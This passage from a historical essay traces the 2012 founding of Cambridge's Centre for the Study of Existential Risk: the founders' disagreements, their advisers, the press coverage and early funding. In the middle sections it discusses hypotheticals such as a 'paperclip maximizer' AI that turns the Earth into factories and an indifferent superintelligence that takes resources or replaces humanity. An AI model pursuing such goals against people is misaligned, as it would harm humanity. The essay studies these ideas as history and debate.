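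They could agree on precautions without agreeing on a probability. Tallinn compared the precautions to a seat belt, which people wear even though a crash is unlikely and the belt occasionally makes things worse. But seat belts are cheap, and accident records show that they work. In 2012 nobody had comparable evidence about which precautions would make AI safer, so the analogy is a better argument for research than for any particular rule.

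### The long road to AI

The most obvious reason for doubt was AI's history. Good's forecast had failed, and the field had gone through several "AI winters", when funding and interest fell because researchers had not delivered what they promised. Price and Tallinn replied that people had once said the same about flying machines. They argued that brains prove intelligence is possible, just as birds proved that flight was.

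Price developed this reply in his 2013 essay. He argued that whatever makes people intelligent is mostly inside their skulls, where scientists can study it, so in principle they could learn to reproduce it artificially. He then asked the sceptics how far they thought machines could get, and whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what that might be.

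This is a good answer to anyone who says that machines will never match people, but a weaker one to someone who expects them to take several centuries, because Price admitted that understanding the brain might be beyond people for the foreseeable future. The joint essay has a similar weakness. Price and Tallinn pointed to the steady growth of computing power and wrote that a rising curve and a horizontal line "seem destined to intersect". But computing power is not the same as intelligence, and they conceded that they did not know how large the gap was. They based their suggested date, the middle of the century, on a study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of how soon computers might be able to emulate a human brain.

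Hossenfelder also thought such machines were much further off than Tallinn believed. In her view, building something with as many connections as a brain would be easier than keeping it running, as a human body does, long enough to learn how the world works. She expected people to enhance their own intelligence instead. One of her readers replied that a machine that can absorb Wikipedia in a few seconds need not take long to learn. This reply covers only learning from text, but durability is also less of a problem for software, which people can copy to a new machine when the old one fails.

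One member of the Cambridge audience had scorned Tallinn's evidence of progress, thinking that he made too much of chess computers and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The criticism was fair, since skill at chess is little evidence of ability at other tasks. The joint essay gave a longer list of separate skills, which did not really answer the criticism.

Another listener, whom Naughton took for an economist, doubted that computers would ever understand context. If understanding context made them dangerous, he said, researchers need only make sure that they never did. Tallinn's own plan to keep AI narrow was similar, but he thought that somebody might go beyond narrow AI by accident, so good intentions would not be enough.

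Naughton left "entertained but unconvinced", and wondered whether Tallinn had strayed into philosophy without knowing the subject well enough. But he noticed that people already took seriously the possibility that biotechnology or nanotechnology might get out of control. He suspected that they dismissed the same worry about computers because they could not imagine a machine cleverer than themselves.

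### Would a smarter successor be so bad?

Hossenfelder also objected that any really intelligent being would see that life is precious, because it takes so much time and so many resources to create. In her view, people destroy life through negligence or stupidity, so the safest AI would be a very intelligent one.

Several readers disagreed. One described a "paperclip maximizer", a program from a paperclip factory that becomes extremely intelligent but keeps its original aim and turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Its intelligence makes it better at pursuing that aim but gives it no reason to adopt a kinder one. Hossenfelder replied that such a machine would discover that diversity is useful, since varied systems survive shocks better. Another reader doubted that a perfectly rational machine would need diversity, and asked whether people would value the kind it produced. The readers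 had the stronger argument, because a machine could keep many kinds of useful things without keeping humans.

Hossenfelder also asked why she should mind if a more intelligent species replaced humanity, provided that nobody suffered and the newcomers preserved some human culture. Tallinn later had a reply for people who said that humanity perhaps did not deserve to survive. He asked whether they had children, because their children are part of humanity. This works against anyone indifferent to a massacre, but Hossenfelder had ruled out suffering. If people gradually merged with machines, or had fewer children until only machines were left, nobody's child would have to die early.

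Price did not answer Hossenfelder's question about a peaceful succession either. He told Sergay that machines with the qualities people value in one another might succeed humans, as their children in some metaphorical sense. He said some people would worry about that outcome and others would not, but he did not say who was right.

### Insecure software and other nearer dangers

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who heard Tallinn's lecture, sent Naughton two objections. The first was that an advanced AI would have no reason to hurry, because it could look after itself on Earth until it found better resources elsewhere, such as on the gas giants. Price and Tallinn addressed neither this objection nor the question of timing in their essays. Indifference to people does not settle the question, since an indifferent AI might leave the Earth alone or might use up the nearest resources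 first.

Madhavapeddy's second objection was that ordinary insecure software was the urgent problem. The computer worm Stuxnet had damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. He thought a successor might set off a dangerous physical system by mistake and wipe out life on Earth, without any advanced AI. He called the discussion of AGI "an unfortunate distraction".

The journalist Wendy Grossman made a similar complaint in *Robot wars* (net.wars, November 2012). She was glad that the three founders were thinking about existential risk, but everyone seemed to be talking about killer robots, and she considered synthetic biology a much more immediate danger. She also worried about autonomous weapons, which can kill the wrong people without superhuman intelligence. Even when a human makes the final decision, someone with only seconds to decide will probably accept the machine's recommendation.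 Grossman had just taken part in a radio discussion in which almost everyone agreed that there was too little evidence to predict when machines might threaten humanity.

Tallinn had chosen AI safety partly because so few others were working on it. That is a reason for a few people to study it, even if other dangers are closer, but it does not answer Grossman's concern that the publicity would leave too little attention for those dangers. Some years later, Price told Sergay that the centre had not yet done very much on cyber risks, which were Madhavapeddy's concern, and would want to do more if it had the resources.

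In 2012, Madhavapeddy warned about insecure systems and wanted people to set aside the subject of AI. Progress in AI has since made those systems more dangerous. In *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (2026), he wrote that he was "genuinely shocked" by an Anthropic model that could find flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help.

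## What the founders set out to build, and where people disagreed

### How the three founders joined forces

Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, when he met Tallinn in Copenhagen. He thought he could be useful as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles. According to Hebden, Price talked to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet. At that meeting they agreed to set up a centre. The lecture was very probably the one on the intelligence stairway, which CSaP (2012) advertised for 1 February. Price also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued up to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

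Price seems to have been working on the idea already. A user on an influenza forum, in a thread titled *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, copied a comment from January 2012 whose writer had heard that Price was trying to set up an organisation at Cambridge. This is hearsay, but it fits with Price having approached Rees before the lecture. By April the plan was public, and readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, were arguing about it.

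Mensing preserves the December 2012 version of the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk's web page. On it the founders wrote that AI, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change might soon threaten humans with extinction. They admitted that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, but thought this was itself a cause for concern. They wanted a multidisciplinary centre within the university for "the study and mitigation" of such risks. They said it would use a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and of its reputation. They asked for offers of money in this prospectus, but named no sum, director or first project.

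Nuclear war was missing from the list, although it had been Rees's main worry in his youth and Russell's in his old age. Price later told Sergay that the centre had concentrated on risks from new technologies because the founders thought these were changing quickly and few people were studying them.

The web page also listed advisers. An undated and probably earlier version, copied on the influenza forum, has 14 names, including Bostrom, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the philosopher David Chalmers and David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk. The list later grew to 23, 13 of them in Cambridge. The additions included Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and Adrian Kent, the physicist who had criticised the safety estimates for the Brookhaven collider. Few of the advisers specialised in existential risk. Price told Hebden that the founders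 had chosen people who were "extremely well-respected" to counter any impression that the subject was flaky.

### The announcement

The University of Cambridge announced the plan to the press on Sunday 25 November 2012. It called the centre a proposal, and Hui reported that the university planned to launch it the following year.

Most of the release was about AI. It began with Good's paper and mentioned that he had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The picture at the top was labelled "Light cycles", apparently after the motorbikes in the science fiction film *Tron*. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change got little more than a mention. Price provided almost all the quotations. Rees, the best known of the three in British science, was not quoted.

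Price said the centre should put a little intellectual effort into "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones". He also hoped to reduce the risk that nobody would be around to celebrate the university's thousandth anniversary, less than two centuries away.

### Biology first or AI first

The founders disagreed about which risk mattered most. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at the FHI in Oxford, described their views soon after the announcement, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). He wrote that Tallinn and Price were very concerned about AI, while Rees put biology first.

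Several years later, Rees told Sergay that he worried about the misuse of biology and computer networks in the short term, and about climate change and the loss of species in the long term. He thought a machine takeover was rather remote, though worth thinking about. He noted that some others expected real stupidity, not artificial intelligence, to be the main threat for the next decade or two.

Tallinn, by contrast, treated the other risks largely as a way to interest people in AI. He called them "gateway drugs" in *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (Popular Science, Winter 2018). He hoped that people drawn to the centre by a widely accepted threat such as climate change would stay because of superintelligent machines. At dinner in a Cambridge college, he told a guest who wanted to discuss the news that he was not interested in near-term risks.

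The centre's early work suggests that its breadth was not only for show, despite that remark. Under Rees's influence it soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, and it opened its monthly seminars in 2015 with a debate about the experiments on the H5N1 flu virus. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied risk by deaths, as Kent had done for the collider, and argued that a year of such research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He added that the work would be too dangerous even if the true figure were a thousand times lower, at two deaths a year. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on the experiments, replied that the world needed the results to decide how much to spend on preparing for a natural pandemic.

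Tallinn could also let Cambridge work on other subjects because he was paying for AI research elsewhere. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations, hoping that at least one approach would succeed. He had given the Singularity Institute more than $600,000 and the FHI more than $310,000. He initially spent close to $200,000 on CSER.

Much of the disagreement comes from which catastrophes each founder counts. Price told Sergay that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people without threatening the species or civilisation. He had to imagine something like a virus that attacked every kind of grass, and with it much of the food supply, before a biological risk became truly existential. Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biological threats at the centre, also doubted that any of them would be an existential risk by itself. Someone who cares mainly about extinction therefore has a reason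 to put AI first. Biology looks much more important by the standard Rees used, since his even odds were about the collapse of civilisation.

Price did not want researchers to draw a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks in their daily work, because the two raise such similar questions. But he thought the difference mattered, and he cited an argument by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit thought the difference between a disease that kills 98% of humanity and one that kills everybody was much greater than most people believe, because the deaths of the last 2% would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. By this argument, extinction is far worse than collapse, provided that the survivors of a collapse would recover.

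The founders and the people around them also disagreed about the facts, especially how soon powerful AI might arrive. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science who joined the advisers, thought human-level AI unlikely in this century or the next. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that he most feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched, but admitted that he was no expert and that experts in many fields predict little better than chance. This uncertainty was a good reason in 2012 for a centre to cover several risks, whatever Tallinn's motive for accepting the arrangement.

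### Government, publicity or research

At the centre's anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn recalled that the founders had wanted three different things: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would increase the subject's impact in the world, and a place for "hardcore" academic research. CSER does not record which founder held which view.

Rees, a member of the House of Lords, told Sergay that Cambridge could help policymakers separate the real dangers from science fiction. But he also thought that politicians would look beyond the next election only if voters and newspapers pressed them to, so for him publicity was partly a means of influencing governments. His example was a 2014 conference on climate and sustainability that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences organised while he was on its council. He believed that the conference had influenced the Pope's letter on the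 environment, and that the letter had helped to build agreement before the Paris climate conference.

Price is also hard to classify. He was a professor but did not see himself as a researcher on these risks. He described his role as "academic engineering", by which he meant building a community that connected scholars in different disciplines with one another, with officials and with technology companies. He told Hebden that the overall goal was to write a metaphorical manual for managing such risks. Tallinn was interested in the subject's reputation, but he also said on a panel in 2021 that the field still needed more "research muscle".

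The three aims compete for the same people's time. A young researcher who wants to become a professor needs to publish and teach, and advising officials takes time away from both. In 2021 CSER acknowledged this trade-off but called it slight. It was still asking how many of its staff wanted academic careers and how many would rather work in government or for charities.

It is also hard to tell whether any of the three approaches works. Rees told Sergay that the centre would more than justify its cost if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by one part in a thousand. Since he put the odds of collapse at even, this would lower them from 50% to 49.95%. That gain would be well worth the cost of a few researchers, but nobody could observe it. A centre like this has to judge itself by things it can count, such as papers, meetings with officials and newspaper stories, and these can increase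 without making anyone safer.

### Does prestige help?

Price thought the subject's poor reputation was itself dangerous. He told Hui that people tended to regard AI risk as "a flakey concern", although nobody knew how serious it was or how soon it might arise. If researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking foolish, nobody would find out. A famous university could change this by giving the subject what he called "academic respectability".

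Some people who already took the subject seriously were less sure. In April 2012, the LessWrong post *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University* welcomed the "good people involved so far" but warned that the results would depend heavily on who ran the centre. In the comments, the poster called Bostrom's involvement one of the greatest causes for hope. The poster expected almost no useful work without someone like him and, using a comparison from Yudkowsky, argued that one could predict the output of a standard university department by imagining "a dumb amoeba" that moves towards status and funding.

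Another reader replied that status and funding are good incentives. Mathematicians gain status by proving theorems, and biomedical engineers get money for devices that work, so both groups do useful things even when their motives are selfish. The same reader thought it odd to offer Bostrom as protection against status-seeking, since he had become eminent himself. Others pointed out that a centre would need status to persuade policymakers.

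The reply is convincing for mathematics, where other people can check a proof. It is weaker for existential risk because, as with Rees's one part in a thousand, nobody can see whether a piece of research has made extinction less likely. Academics may therefore respect work that is clever or fashionable instead. The founders could not rely on prestige to direct people towards useful work, though this doesn't show that prestige is harmful.

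One reader had the opposite worry, that Bostrom was involved at all. If the same few people advised every organisation, they might all overlook the same danger. The reader cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. Perhaps something usually destroys civilisations before they spread. They would probably have noticed the same puzzle and looked for the danger, so if they still died, it may be very hard to foresee. Humanity would therefore need many people thinking independently. Someone objected that the danger might be hard to avoid rather than hard to foresee, and the reader accepted that the paradox does not distinguish between the two.

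The case for independent thinkers holds without the paradox. The reader's concern proved reasonable, because after the announcement Price approached the FHI about raising money together, and Bostrom became one of the leaders of a joint grant application. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's first manager, also came from the FHI. The field was so small that the founders had few other places to look, and the wide range of their other advisers reduced the problem.

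Prestige seems to have helped the subject's reputation. By 2015 Price believed that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, partly because of CSER, and in 2021 Tallinn thought that having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one title had helped. Neither is a neutral witness, and much else had changed by 2015. For example, the founders of the AI company DeepMind had begun to voice concern about AI risk, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to another safety organisation that year. Prestige did less for the centre's finances. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly imagine that the university "just gives you money" if famous people set up a centre.

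### The *Terminator* coverage

Ó hÉigeartaigh described the publicity of November 2012 as a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash", and Google News soon listed 119 sources. One LessWrong reader checked the 16 stories linked in the post about the headlines and found that 11 referred to the *Terminator* films in the text and eight had a picture from them. Only one had neither a *Terminator* picture nor any mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or of HAL, the computer in *2001*. The post's writer had picked the stories, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the coverage.

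The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* is a good example. It ran a photograph of the Terminator and explained how the fictional computer Skynet became self-aware and fought back against humans. It said the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising, but Price had used that word about dismissing a risk that nobody understood. Further down, the story quotes him on machines that would not be malicious but would simply have interests that "don't include us", which is almost the opposite of what the photograph suggested.

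Other outlets did much the same. In *The Independent*, Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) mentioned HAL and the film *I, Robot*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not" and confused the project's name with the centre's. The LessWrong reader counted *New Scientist* as the exception. Its article, Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), quoted Rees and covered nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change as well as robots.

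Rees also wrote about the subject in *The Guardian*. The LessWrong reader found his article short and clear, with no science fiction and more about the other risks, and wondered whether the founders disagreed. The heading above the article still mentioned *Terminator*. An American public radio programme that interviewed Rees, published by WNYC Studios, began with a clip from the film.

The university's press release opened with ultra-intelligent machines and a Kubrick film, which made it easy for journalists to choose the pictures they did. If it had opened with Rees and engineered viruses, it would probably have produced less coverage, and more of that coverage would have resembled the *New Scientist* story.

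Whether the publicity helped depends on what the founders wanted from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh was glad that the term "existential risk" was reaching people at all. One LessWrong reader thought that killer robots could lead curious readers to drones, then to narrow AI and finally to general AI. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened. The coverage looks like a poor start for Price's aim of making the subject respectable. Sundaram, the synthetic biologist on the anniversary panel, saw a similar problem some years later, when articles about "supermen saving the world" and the top ten risks appeared in her first week at the centre. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering", although the discussions inside it were much more rigorous.

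### What existed at the end of 2012

By December 2012 the centre had a name, three founders, a group of advisers, a website and a mailing list. It had no staff, long-term funding or published research. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in November that it did not yet exist "in a practical sense" and that the founders were still gathering seed money. Hebden says he joined that month, but he wrote at the time that he had no official role.

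It is also unclear when Tallinn gave his money. *Popular Science* links it to 2012, while the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* says only that the centre began with his generous donation. If the founders were still looking for seed money in late November, he probably paid most or all of his donation in 2013.

This slow start explains why people give different dates for CSER's foundation. It celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2021, counting from the taxi ride. The three founders made their agreement in early 2012, LessWrong readers knew about it by April, and Price dates the centre's online existence to the launch of its website in June. Cambridge used November 2012, the month of the announcement, in its case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. August 2013 is the best date for the centre as an institution, because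 by then it had a host, money and a manager. Hebden wrote in April 2015 that it was still not a physical place, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due that summer.

Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities hosted CSER, and Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he looked for grants. CSER now belongs to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023, and studies biological, environmental and AI risks. The institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* lists Amadae as CSER's director in 2026. The FHI, which had lent CSER its first manager, closed in 2024.
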